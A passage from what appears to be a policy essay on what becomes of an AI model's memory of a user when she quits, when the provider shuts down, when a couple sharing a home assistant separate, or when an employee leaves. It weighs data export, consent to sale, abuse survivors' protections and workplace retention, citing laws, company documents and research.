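The test still works if the assistant's job is to connect her with help. If she closes the app and calls someone, a reply that gave the number of a crisis line and asked whether there was someone she could call has succeeded, while "Stay and talk to me" has not. If she says she is in immediate danger, the assistant can reasonably keep the conversation open, but only until she has reached a person. It should let her choose that person. Suggesting Tom because he is her husband could be a bad mistake if the entry about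 her marriage is right.

China's Measures impose both duties but don't explain how to combine them. Article 13 requires a provider that detects extreme emotion to respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user's life is at risk, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Article 19 requires the provider to stop when the user asks to leave. For most distressed users, one supportive message followed by an immediate exit would probably satisfy both articles. A threat to life justifies doing more, even though the emergency contact on Maya's account may well be Tom.

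Providers also have to decide who counts as distressed. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable users and propose considering mental state as well. That would suit this case, since Maya is neither a child nor elderly. But the provider would have to infer her mental state from her messages, adding another sensitive conclusion about her just as she asked it to delete everything. The provider should use that conclusion only to choose its reply, then delete it. Outside auditors should also check how often the system treats ordinary goodbyes as emergencies, because a company could use a loose definition of distress to delay anyone who sounds upset.

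The assistant can stop using its memory of Maya immediately. A locked grace period would give her time to change her mind, so the assistant does not need to persuade her to keep her data that night.

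## The company shuts the service down

When a provider closes an assistant, all its users have to leave at the same time, including some who haven't opened the app for months and will miss the announcement. If a user later finds that a download is broken, there may be nobody left to fix it.

### Four closures

Soulmate, a companion app with a few thousand active users, closed in 2023 after its owners sold the company. Users had about a week's warning, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Mike Hepp used the time to question his companion, Sam, and used her answers to build a copy in another app, Kindroid. He gave the copy a backstory in which a hurricane had destroyed Soulmate's offices. Another user asked her companion whether to recreate it elsewhere, and it told her not to.

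Dot, another companion app, gave more notice. *Personalized AI companion app Dot is shutting down* (Perez and Zeff, 2025) reported on 5 September that the app would run until 5 October so that users could download their data. According to AI Engineer, Dot stored structured memories with dates and statuses, which helped it answer questions about unfinished tasks. A download can preserve those details, but when the app closed, users lost the search that found the right memory at the right moment.

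HereAfter let people record stories about their lives so that relatives could ask a question aloud and hear the matching recording. Its one-off plan cost $199.99 (小金牙, 2026, *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意*). HereAfter told customers that buyers of such plans would "never pay again", and that everyone could download their recordings if it ever closed. In its closing notice, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, which the trade press reported in July 2026, HereAfter tells users to request their recordings by email. The notice gives no closing or deletion date, and the page still had a "Try for free" button under the announcement.

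Limitless, which sold a pendant that recorded its wearer's conversations, closed in Europe because Meta bought it in December 2025. Pscheid reported in *Meta Acquires Limitless AI* that users in the EU and the UK lost access immediately. He was writing for Hedy, a competitor, which told those users they had until 19 December to export their data before Meta deleted it.

| | Notice | What users could take | What they lost with the software |
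|---|---|---|---|
| Soulmate | About a week | Whatever they copied themselves | The companion |
| Dot | 30 days | Their data, on request in the app's settings | The companion and its memory search |
| HereAfter | No closing date given | Audio recordings, on request by email | Spoken questions and answers |
| Limitless (EU and UK) | None for access, about two weeks for export | Transcripts and audio files | The recording service and its search |

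### How users react

Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, began a study after seeing Soulmate users discuss the app's closure online, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered her open-ended questions. They knew that the companion was not a person, but most described the loss as a death, literal or metaphorical. Most coped by saving their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform. The participants volunteered through a forum for the app, so they were probably more attached to it than most users, though Syracuse University notes that a few were only disappointed.

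De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. The users rated how much they would expect to mourn each loss on a 100-point scale, giving 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite other app as by losing Replika, so the difference was specifically in mourning. Replika's chief executive helped recruit the participants through the company's official channels, which probably attracted loyal customers.

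The same researchers also studied a real loss, Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023. The company made the change without warning after Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The researchers used software to classify the emotions in 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, partly because people were posting about four times as much. As a share of all posts, they rose from about 25% to about 38%. There was no such increase in the same weeks of 2022. This is good evidence that the update upset people who post about Replika, but the tone of posts does not measure anyone's mental health.

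How a company explains an ending may also matter. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. People who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves described more closure. The second group may have been less attached, but the finding is still a reason for companies to state plainly that a shutdown is final and to give people enough time to say goodbye before it happens.

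### When the memory survives and the model does not

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. Many users had grown attached to the model's warm manner. OpenAI had withdrawn it once before, in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after users protested. This time OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Their chats and saved memories stayed in their accounts, where newer models could use them.

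The simple model of memory from earlier, in which the prompt is the stored statements M followed by the query q, shows what these users lost. If θ stands for the model's weights, a reply depends on both:

reply = f(θ, [M ∥ q])

Retiring GPT-4o changed the model but left users' stored memories intact. If a company shuts down its service but provides a good export, users also keep their memories, but they lose the model and the software that chose which memories to use.

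M matters more to someone like Maya, who mainly wants short answers and a record of her allergy, but θ may matter more to someone attached to a companion. De Freitas and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged whether someone was still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories. This fits the reaction to Replika's 2023 update, when users mourned companions whose behaviour had changed but whose records were still there.

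Closures in China offer similar but less clear evidence. ByteDance ended the personas in its Doubao app in July 2026 and gave users three months to move them to a sister app, Maoxiang, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. One user, Tang, moved the fictional characters she had written but gave up because the new app showed advertisements and its AI easily fell out of character. The two apps' servers are not connected, so the move may have lost some records as well as changing the model. Hepp, by contrast, felt that his rebuilt Sam had "picked up where we left off".

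A data export doesn't solve this problem, because the laws on access and portability cover personal data, not a company's model. A provider can keep an old model available for a while, as OpenAI did in 2025. In late March 2023, Replika let users who had joined before February return to the earlier version. Neither company was closing, though. A failing company could release its model's weights, but it may not own them if it built its app on another firm's model.

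### What a buyer gets

An assistant's memory of its users may be among the few things a failing company has left to sell. American bankruptcy law has a special rule for personal data because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that promised never to share its customers' details and then tried to sell them when it failed in 2000. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and the company eventually destroyed its customer list. Since 2005, section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code has restricted such sales by bankrupt companies whose privacy policies prohibit passing personal data to outsiders. The company can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with its policy, or if a court appoints a privacy ombudsman, finds that no one has shown the sale would break other laws, and approves it.

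Section 363 offers little protection when a company's privacy policy allows it to transfer customers' information, and most policies do. HereAfter answered "Nope. Never." when asked whether it would sell that information, a promise that could trigger the rule. But the rule applies only in bankruptcy, and a small company can close without filing for it.

The biggest test so far came when the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with about 15 million customers. Its privacy statement said that it could sell their data in a bankruptcy, and that the statement would still apply to the data afterwards. About 1.9 million customers asked it to delete their data. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to prevent a sale without customers' express consent.

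In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policies, to keep letting customers delete their data, and to email them before the sale closed. Most of the states dropped their objections, but California and a few others maintained that their genetic privacy laws required customers to opt in.

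23andMe's buyer volunteered to keep the company's privacy promises, as had Regeneron, the drug company that won an earlier round of bidding, so the case does not show what a court would do if a buyer wanted to drop them. The FTC has long held that a company needs people's agreement before it applies a materially weaker privacy policy to data it already has, which would help protect an assistant's users. But 23andMe's customers also had state laws written specifically for genetic data, and an assistant's users have no equivalent for their chats.

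Many transfers of data happen outside bankruptcy. In 2023, Squarespace bought ten million domain registrations and the associated customer accounts from Google Domains, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Domains to shut down* asked whether this counted as selling personal information. California's privacy law generally does not treat data transfers in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy as sales. A company that promises never to "sell" an assistant's memory of a user could therefore transfer it to whoever buys the company.

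### Should a sale require fresh consent?

A buyer could reasonably argue that emailing every user to ask permission again would defeat the purpose of the sale. Most people ignore such emails, so the buyer would get only a fraction of the memories, and users who wanted the assistant to carry on would find that it had forgotten them. Creditors would also get less. If the buyer keeps the original company's promises, users may be no worse off.

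That argument works better for an address list than for an assistant's memory. Maya told her assistant about her mother's diagnosis because she wanted help, and she chose which company to tell. The buyer might be an advertiser or a lender that could use what the assistant knows about her joint mortgage, or its conclusion that she is unhappy in her marriage. The same promises can protect her less if the new owner has more reason to stretch them. Germany's data protection authorities already require consent before the buyer of a company's assets can take over customers' health data and other sensitive categories of data.

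An assistant's memory should therefore move to a new owner only if the user agrees after learning who the buyer is and what it plans to do. The seller should delete the memories of users who don't answer by the deadline. It could still sell its software, its brand and the accounts of users who agreed. Maya can't consent on behalf of her mother or the client whose price list she uploaded. The buyer should be able to use their information to help Maya, but not to train models or build profiles of anyone else.

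Recordings like HereAfter's should by default go to a locked archive for some years instead of being deleted automatically. If the person who made them has died and the family misses an email, deletion could destroy the only copy of a parent's voice. The buyer or liquidator should not be able to use the archive for anything else.

### What a fair closure requires

Thirty days' notice, as Dot gave, is a reasonable minimum for an app that people open every day. It is short for one they use occasionally, though China's notice rule doesn't guarantee even thirty days. A company doesn't have to keep the whole service running until the final shutdown. Rhizome's *Announcement to Conifer Users* (2025) describes a plan to close Conifer, a tool for archiving web pages, in stages. Users would be unable to add material from May 2026, and from June a simpler application would keep their existing collections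 available. An assistant could stop answering questions after a month but leave the download page open for another two. The company should email several reminders, since people who have stopped opening the app are the most likely to miss the deadline.

The export has to work after the service has gone. A simple test is to open it on a computer with no internet connection. The chat service Straico, which closed in July 2026 because it could not afford its rising costs, let users save conversations as PDF or text files, which pass this test (*Shutdown Announcement*). An assistant's export should also include its memories and mark which ones are the system's own conclusions. Maya could then search the file for her allergy, even if she never imports it into another assistant.

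Users also need a deletion date, which should come after the download period and cover contractors' copies. GummySearch, a tool for researching Reddit discussions, gave a year's warning and named 1 December 2026 as the day it would delete all user data. HereAfter's customers have no deletion date, so they don't know how long they have to ask for their recordings or when the company will stop holding them.

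The notice should also tell users whether anyone is buying the company or its data. If a buyer appears after the notice goes out, the company should write to users again and ask for their consent before it transfers anything.

### When the money has run out

A company that closes because it has run out of money may say it can't pay for any of this. Staff leave, suppliers stop extending credit, and creditors want whatever is left. StoryFile, which makes interactive video interviews, reported assets of at most $500,000 and debts of at least $1 million when it filed for bankruptcy in 2024, according to 小金牙. Its chief executive said it was setting up a fallback so families could still reach their material if the company failed. StoryFile survived, but bankruptcy is a bad time to start building such a fallback.

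The objection is convincing for the model, which is expensive to run, but much weaker for the memory. If a service has a million users with 20 megabytes of text each, a generous estimate for two years of chats, it has 20 terabytes to store. At about two cents per gigabyte a month, that costs around $400 a month. Audio and video take more space, but for text the larger expense is staff time, especially if employees have to answer each request by email, as at HereAfter. A download button that the company built while it was financially healthy removes most of that work.

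The company can also put money in escrow early. An independent party holds enough to pay for a few months of storage, the notices and the final deletion, and releases it if the company fails. The agreement has to prevent creditors from claiming the money. The escrow agent should hold the money and the instructions, but not a copy of everyone's memories, which would give thieves another target. Escrow makes particular sense for companies that sell lifetime plans, since they take the money years before they have to provide the service.

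Storing the memory on the user's own device, in an open format, would make the user least dependent on the company. If the company disappeared, the user would still have the file, and the liquidator would have less to sell. But people lose phones, and a backup with another provider brings back some of the same problems. The software may also depend on a remote server. Embodied, which made a $799 children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing after a funding round collapsed, and that the robot would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Embodied then released software that let owners run a replacement server at home, which kept some robots working, but only in families with someone able to set it up.

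## A couple who shared a home assistant separate

A kitchen speaker answers everyone in the home, so when a couple separate, the assistant's memory contains things each of them told it, including things about the other. Suppose Maya and Tom have shared one assistant for two years, on a kitchen speaker and on their phones, and Tom set it up in his name.

### Who controls a household's memory

Hundreds of millions of customers use the new version of Alexa, according to Amazon (2026). The most capable version, Alexa+, has one account owner, who can invite other adults to share the account. Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App* explains that each guest gets a profile and can manage the speakers and smart home devices. But Amazon ties recordings and transcripts to the Amazon account, and Tom can play, read and delete them in Alexa's privacy settings.

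Alexa can recognise people by voice but doesn't keep their notes separate. If Maya asks Alexa+ to remember the date of her mother's scan, anyone using a device logged into the account can access the note, as Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* warns. Tom, the account holder, can also remove Maya's profile, after which she can't open it. According to Amazon's *Remove an Alexa Profile*, the account holder's own profile can't be removed.

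Google separates people's data better. If Maya has turned on Voice Match, which recognises her voice, Gemini for Home saves her requests to her own Google account, for 18 months by default (Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*). Facts about the household, such as the dog's name, go into a separate store called saved information. Only adult administrators can use most of Ask Home, the part of the app that manages this store. An administrator can erase the whole store by saying "Forget everything you remember" and confirming (Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*).

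Any administrator of a Google home can remove any other administrator. If Maya leaves, the speakers stay and keep working for Tom. Google lists in detail what happens to cameras, thermostats and video history when someone leaves a home, but doesn't mention saved information.

Saved facts can also make surveillance easier. Since May 2026, Gemini has been able to combine them with home camera footage. In Google's example, reported in Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026), a user saves the nanny's name and later asks when the nanny came home. A husband could ask the same question about his wife. Google lets household managers restrict video searches to people whose voices it recognises, but that wouldn't stop a husband whose voice it recognises.

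Many couples share one ChatGPT login instead of using separate profiles, although OpenAI's terms forbid this. Either partner can then read and delete everything. The system also treats them as one person, so its memory summary might describe a user who is allergic to penicillin, follows Tom's football team and is unhappy in her marriage.

### Why ownership is a poor guide

Giving the account owner control is simple, because the provider has a contract with one person and can't be expected to investigate who said what at home. But ownership mostly shows who bought the speaker or set it up, not whom the stored information is about. If the account is in Tom's name, Amazon can't tell from that whether a saved detail about an ill mother refers to his mother or his partner's.

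A couple may end up with one account owner without deliberately choosing one. Alexa+ doesn't let people switch accounts on a device. Amazon advises families either to have each adult upgrade separately or to put all the household's devices under one account. The second option is convenient while the couple are together, but it gives one of them control when they separate.

Even an ordinary online account can be hard to stop sharing. In *The Burden of Ending Online Account Sharing*, Obada-Obieh, Huang and Beznosov (2020) interviewed 25 people who had stopped sharing an account in the previous year. Participants described the mental effort of ending the arrangement and the awkwardness of removing someone's access.

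In abusive relationships, owning a device or account can be a means of control. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) reports on focus groups with 39 survivors and interviews with 50 professionals who work on such cases. Most of the attacks they described needed little skill. The abuser knew the password, or had bought the phone or paid for the family plan, and used the product's ordinary menus. Security designed to keep strangers out does not stop someone who is entitled to sign in.

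For *Stories from Survivors* (2017), Matthews, O'Leary and colleagues interviewed 15 survivors of partner abuse and divided their experience into living under the abuser's control, escaping, and living apart. Privacy matters most urgently during the escape, when someone may be looking for a lawyer or a place to live without the other person finding out. People now ask assistants for help with these searches.

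A shared account can reveal such plans even if nobody reads the chats. The US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2023), noted that the call log on a shared phone plan can show calls to a helpline, and that the account may reveal the phone's precise location. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe similar features: a history of how members of the household use connected devices, and an indicator that shows approved contacts whether someone is near a speaker. If Tom moved out and kept the account, he might be able to tell when Maya turned off the lights.

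It is harder to say how often this happens. California's legislature cites a finding that 97% of domestic violence programmes report abusers misusing technology, but that is the share of programmes that have seen the problem, not the share of victims who experience it. The two studies of survivors recruited people who had already suffered abuse, and both predate assistants that write a profile of the user. They explain how a shared memory could be misused, but they can't be used to estimate how many separating couples face the danger.

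### Laws that separate accounts

American law already lets some people leave a shared account without the owner's permission. Under the Safe Connections Act of 2022, a survivor can send a mobile phone carrier evidence of abuse, and the carrier must move either the survivor's line or the abuser's off the shared plan within two business days, regardless of who owns the account. The FCC's *Supporting Survivors of Domestic and Sexual Violence* (2023) put the Act into effect. According to EPIC's *FCC Implements Safe Connections Act to Support Survivors of Domestic Violence* (2023), the rules also keep helpline calls out of the call logs customers can see and require police to get a court order before they can see a separation request.

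State laws extend the idea to other devices. The dates in the table come from the laws' official records and from the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Compliance Date of July 15, 2024* (2024), Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*, the IAPP, and the Consumer Federation of California's *CFC Co-Sponsored Bill Protecting Domestic Violence Survivors from Tracking in Their Cars* (2024).

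| Law | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Connections Act (federal) | A survivor can split a shared phone plan | Carriers have had to comply since July 2024 |
| New York S07926 | A protection order can bar someone from remotely controlling devices in the victim's home | Signed in November 2020 |
| California and New York car laws | A survivor can end an abuser's access to a connected car | In effect since 2025; the last part of California's starts in 2028 |
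| California SB 50 | A survivor can end an abuser's access to a connected device or its account | In force since January 2026 |
| New York A 3592 | A court could transfer control of a device to another member of the household | In committee, last action January 2026 |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) comes closest to the case of a home assistant. Under the bill, the survivor must prove the abuse, for example with a police report or a social worker's signed statement, but doesn't need a conviction. The company then has two business days either to end the abuser's access or to explain how to reset the device without a password. It may not tell the abuser that it has cut off his access. Google, by contrast, notifies people when someone uses its ordinary controls to remove them from a home.

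SB 50 does little about the assistant's memory. A reset removes the account holders from the speaker, but the recordings are in Amazon's cloud, under Tom's account. The survivor must also show that she has exclusive legal possession or control of the device. If Maya moved out and left the speaker with Tom, she probably couldn't use the law at all, though he would still have two years of her requests to the speaker. The law also fits a shared ChatGPT login badly, because a request under it has to identify a physical device.

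The phone law is a better model because it lets a person leave with what is hers. But a phone line normally has one user, while a sentence like "our mortgage is up for renewal" is about two people. Both laws require proof of abuse, which makes sense if a company is locking somebody out, but Maya shouldn't need proof to get a copy of what she said herself.

### How far European law reaches into a home

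The GDPR does not apply to people's "purely personal or household" activities, so Tom has no duties to Maya as a controller when he reads the shared history at home. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this exception narrowly. It ruled that the exception did not cover a church volunteer who published details about her colleagues online (*Lindqvist*, 2003) or a homeowner whose security camera filmed the street (*Ryneš*, 2014). Tom would probably lose the exception if he posted Maya's chats online.

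Amazon and Google cannot rely on the exception, so Maya can ask them directly to hand over or erase her data, even though the account is Tom's. The European Data Protection Board said in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants that every user should have these rights, registered or not. Maya would have difficulty proving which recordings are of her. A stored voice profile would help, but it is itself a sensitive record.

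Tom can request data too, and a provider that sends the account owner everything in the account will send him Maya's words. Deleting them first may not prevent this. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* says that Amazon may still include data in its reply to an access request while it is processing the deletion. Before answering a request from a shared account, providers should check whose data they are sending and leave out anything that someone in the household has asked them to delete.

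### What happens to a child's recordings

In May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over Alexa's handling of children's data. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases when parents asked. The recordings were useful for training, since children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, to delete inactive child accounts, and not to train on data that parents had asked it to delete.

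Amazon now removes a child's profile after 18 months without activity, unless a parent opts out. Parents can also review and delete a child's recordings. Those controls suit parents who agree, but after a separation, one parent may own the account and be able to listen to what the child said about the other. Each parent's assistant needs practical facts about the child, such as allergies and school times, so the provider should copy those to both. It should not copy the child's conversations to either parent.

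The American law behind the case, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, gives rights to parents and covers only children under 13. It has no provision for when a child turns 18. By then, the father's account might hold thousands of requests from a girl who grew up with a smart speaker, along with her parents' worries and the system's guesses about her.

The best protection is for the provider to keep much less. If it deletes children's recordings after a few months, there will be little left to hand over. At 18, the young woman should receive whatever remains of her own words, in an account that her parents can't open, and choose what to keep. If she doesn't reply after several reminders, the provider should delete it. She should be able to see the system's conclusions about her, but her new assistant should not start with them, because a fear of the dark she had at nine doesn't belong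 in an adult's profile. Her parents' remarks about her are harder to handle because they made them in confidence. In Europe she could ask for those as well, and the provider would have to weigh her parents' privacy against her request.

### Splitting the six entries

Either partner should be able to start a split, whoever owns the account. As soon as one of them does, the provider should lock the old memory, so that neither can search it or wipe it, and open a new one for each person. Statements go to the person who made them. Facts about joint property go to both. The provider deletes conclusions about one partner that the other could have read, and keeps disputed items locked. Maya's entries would then divide like this:

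| Entry | Maya's new memory | Tom's new memory | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Yes | No | She said it, about herself |
| Her mother's diagnosis | Yes | No | She said it, and her mother never agreed to tell Tom's assistant |
| Client's price list | Only until she returns or deletes it | No | It belongs to her work |
| Joint mortgage | Yes | Yes | Both of them owe the money |
| Unhappy in her marriage | No | No | The system inferred it, and Tom could have read it |
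| Prefers short answers | Yes | Only if he asks for it | She said it or the system noticed it about her |

The system withholds its conclusion about Maya's marriage even from Maya, because Tom can find it as long as it sits in a shared account. Her own chats move to her new account, where the system could draw the conclusion again and only she could see it.

The provider can't divide a memory summary that mixes both partners' information. It should delete the summary and write two new ones, each from one person's messages. That requires records of who said what. Some of this information already exists, since Alexa users can filter their uploaded files by profile, according to Amazon's *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+*.

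With a shared ChatGPT login, there may be no record of who typed what. The provider should ask each person separately what they want their new assistant to know, then look for matching entries. If it instead showed the couple the whole list and asked each of them to claim entries, Tom would see everything Maya had said. The allergy needs particular care. If the provider wrongly assigns it to Tom, Maya's assistant will have no record of an allergy that could kill her, and Tom's will be needlessly cautious about his antibiotics.

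If disputed items are locked, either partner could annoy the other by disputing everything. A dispute by Tom should therefore never delay Maya's copy of her own statements, and the lock should expire after perhaps 90 days unless a court extends it. In an ordinary separation, the provider should tell Tom about the split, but if Maya reports abuse, a message to him could put her in danger. Entries that suddenly disappear could also alert him, so she should be able to take her copy without Tom being notified and decide later when the old account changes.

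### One partner deletes the evidence

Suppose Tom uses the speaker to frighten Maya after he moves out. He turns the heating off at night, unlocks the front door remotely and sends her threatening messages. He then deletes the history, which he can do because he owns the account. American courts can penalise people who destroy evidence when they expect a lawsuit, but Maya would first have to know the records had existed.

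Police can ask Amazon for the records with a warrant. A New Jersey law of November 2026 gives social media companies 72 hours, and other providers five business days, to answer warrants in domestic violence and stalking cases, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *New NJ law sets deadlines for tech firms on domestic violence warrants* (2026). These deadlines don't help if the records have already been deleted. A legal hold would preserve them, but it might come too late.

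Once either partner has asked for a split, the provider could keep a locked copy of anything deleted from the shared account for 30 days and release it only to a court or the police. But this could hurt the person it is meant to protect. If Maya had asked the assistant about women's refuges and deleted the question, she would want it gone immediately. The account owner must never be able to restore the locked copy. Either partner should also be able to delete a request immediately, leaving no locked copy, if it had no effect on the other. This would cover Maya's question about refuges, but not a message Tom sent her or a command that unlocked her door.

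### One partner asks what the other said

Tom asks the kitchen speaker, "What has Maya been saying about me?" If her notes are in Alexa+, he might get an answer. T3's *I'm always forgetting where I put my things*, a review of Gemini's memory on a home speaker, advises people not to store anything too personal, because anyone can activate the speaker and ask. That advice is sensible for a bank password, but less useful to someone who confided in an assistant before she knew her marriage was ending.

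Telling the model to keep Maya's secrets isn't enough, because anything in the prompt can influence the answer. If the entry about the marriage is in the prompt when Tom asks for ideas for an anniversary trip, the assistant might suggest a counsellor. It is safer to keep Maya's private entries out of the prompt altogether. If M_T stands for what Tom told the assistant and M_J for what the couple agreed to share, his question q should produce the prompt

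p = [M_T ∪ M_J ∥ q]

The assistant should also give the same reply, such as "I can only discuss things you've told me or that you both chose to share," whether or not Maya has said anything about him. If it replied "That's private," he would know that she had. Voice recognition makes mistakes, and a recording of Maya might fool it, so the assistant should send sensitive answers to the phone of the person who owns the information.

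One drawback of this rule is that if Maya collapsed and a paramedic asked about her allergies, the assistant would not answer Tom's question about penicillin. While they lived together, she could have put the allergy in the shared part of the assistant's memory. Once they have separated, the medical information on her phone's lock screen is a better place for it.

### A divorce court orders disclosure

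Divorcing couples usually have to disclose their finances, and a court can order them to produce other relevant documents. In the United States, federal law generally stops email and messaging companies from giving the contents of an account to a private litigant who sends a subpoena, though it is less clear how that law applies to chats with an AI. Tom's lawyer would therefore normally ask Maya for her chats, and a judge could order her to produce them.

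She may have asked the assistant about the divorce. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a New York federal judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. If someone uses an assistant to plan a custody case, the other side might be able to read the conversation.

A court order is still very different from Tom searching the chats himself. In *Tchenguiz v Imerman* (2010), a husband kept his files on a computer system he shared with his wife's brothers, and one of them copied the files to help her in the divorce. England's Court of Appeal held that the files were confidential even though the brothers controlled the system, and that the wife could not keep copies just because her husband might have hidden assets. She had to use the court's procedures to obtain them. By the same reasoning, Tom's password to a shared assistant would not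 entitle him to collect Maya's chats for his lawyer.

The order should cover only what the dispute is about. In a case about money, that includes the mortgage and any chats about savings, but not her mother's diagnosis. The client's price list would rarely matter. The entry about the marriage is poor evidence because it is a language model's guess, and it may also be irrelevant where the law doesn't require either spouse to prove fault. In a dispute over children, a lawyer might want to use it to suggest that Maya was not coping. The judge should then look at the chats behind it, which would show the date and context of a single bad evening.

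## An employee leaves and the employer keeps the assistant's memory

Suppose Maya's employer pays for ChatGPT Business, a plan for companies. When she accepted the invitation to the company's workspace, she merged her personal ChatGPT workspace into it to keep everything in one place. Two years later she resigns, and on her last afternoon someone in IT removes her from the workspace.

When the employee leaves, she immediately loses access to her work and to her old personal chats and memories. Merging her personal workspace into the company's moved those chats and memories there and deleted the personal workspace, and OpenAI cannot reverse the merge. When she signs in again, she finds a new, empty personal workspace, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace lifecycle and migration in ChatGPT Business*. Business workspaces have no data export, so she would have had to copy what she wanted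 by hand before she left.

When a company removes a departing employee from its OpenAI workspace, OpenAI keeps her chats and files. On Business plans it keeps them indefinitely, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. On Enterprise and Edu plans, it keeps them for as long as the organisation has chosen, which might be 90 days or forever. If she returns before they are deleted, OpenAI restores them. Her projects (folders for chats and files on one subject) pass to a workspace owner, but this does not let the owner see the employee's own conversations and files.

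This protects her less than it seems to. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns staff that an administrator may be able to read, export, keep or delete what they typed, depending on the plan and settings. Owners of a ChatGPT Business workspace can't automatically open a member's chats, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. Enterprise owners can get conversations, files and memories through OpenAI's auditing tool, the Compliance API. Until May 2026, OpenAI's Enterprise privacy terms stated that each employee's conversations were visible only to that employee. ConductAtlas recorded the change to terms that let administrators view, export and delete them.

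Keeping a former employee's Business account may not help the employer much. Memories belong to one account and nobody can transfer them to a colleague, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. Maya's account could hold both the client's price list and her mother's diagnosis for years, while her successor asks the client to send the list again.

### Copilot keeps its memory in the mailbox

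Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, stores its memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. They include facts the user asked it to save and details it inferred from chats. Microsoft tells administrators that they can search, export and delete both kinds. Administrators can also find temporary chats. If Copilot had inferred that Maya was unhappy in her marriage, an administrator could read that.

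*Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, shows how a company's lawyers would search the account. Memories appear as contact cards, mixed in with the user's real contacts. For chats, an optional setting adds the rest of the conversation from 12 hours before each match to 12 hours after. A search for a client's name could therefore bring up a question Maya had asked in the same chat that evening about her mother's treatment.

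An employer's usual deletion rules don't apply to these memories. A company that deletes Copilot chats after three months still has the saved memories that came from them, until the user or an administrator deletes those too. As of May 2026, legal holds did not cover memories either, so a user could delete one that the company had a duty to preserve. Microsoft (2026) planned to give administrators the option, starting that September, to keep old versions of memories. That would help in a lawsuit, but it might also preserve an entry that Maya had deleted.

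Microsoft normally deletes a mailbox about 30 days after the organisation deletes the user's account, and the hidden folder should be deleted with it. But companies often keep a departing employee's mailbox so that someone can answer her clients, and the assistant's memories of her probably stay as well.

Copilot is also gaining a "communication memory", which summarises highlights from emails, chats and meetings. Microsoft's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025) describes a feature with good provenance, since each memory links to its source, and users can export their memories. But they can delete a memory only by deleting the source message. The first purpose of these memories is to answer questions about people, so the assistants of Maya's colleagues may hold summaries about her, drawn from emails she sent those colleagues, long after her own account has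 gone.

### Whom the leaver can ask

The employer is normally the controller of a work account, because it decides what staff use the assistant for and how long to keep the results. OpenAI's consumer terms and privacy policy do not apply to a managed account, so Maya has to send any request to the company she has just left.

Her rights of access and erasure under the GDPR don't end with the job. The company can refuse to erase records it needs for tax, pensions or a legal claim. It would struggle to justify keeping her allergy or diagnosis on those grounds, because the GDPR protects health data more strictly. The right to portability helps her less because, as *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) points out, it doesn't cover inferred data.

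An employee's private remarks remain private even if she typed them into a work account. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with a sales engineer whose employer read his private messages on an account he had opened for client enquiries. The court held that an employer's rules cannot remove all private life from the workplace, and it faulted the Romanian courts for not checking whether the engineer had been warned about the monitoring. In the United States, California's privacy law has covered employees since 2023, but most other states' privacy laws exclude them.

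### COLLEAGUE.SKILL

An employer can also use a former employee's records to continue her work. COLLEAGUE.SKILL, an open-source program for this purpose, went viral in China after its release on 30 March 2026. Zhou Tianyi, an engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it in under four hours. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* quotes Zhou's description of when to use it: "your colleague quit, leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs".

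A skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent loads when a task calls for them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, define the finished package as

S = (A, M, L)

where A is the set of generated files, M is the information needed to install them, and L is the package's history, including its version number and corrections.

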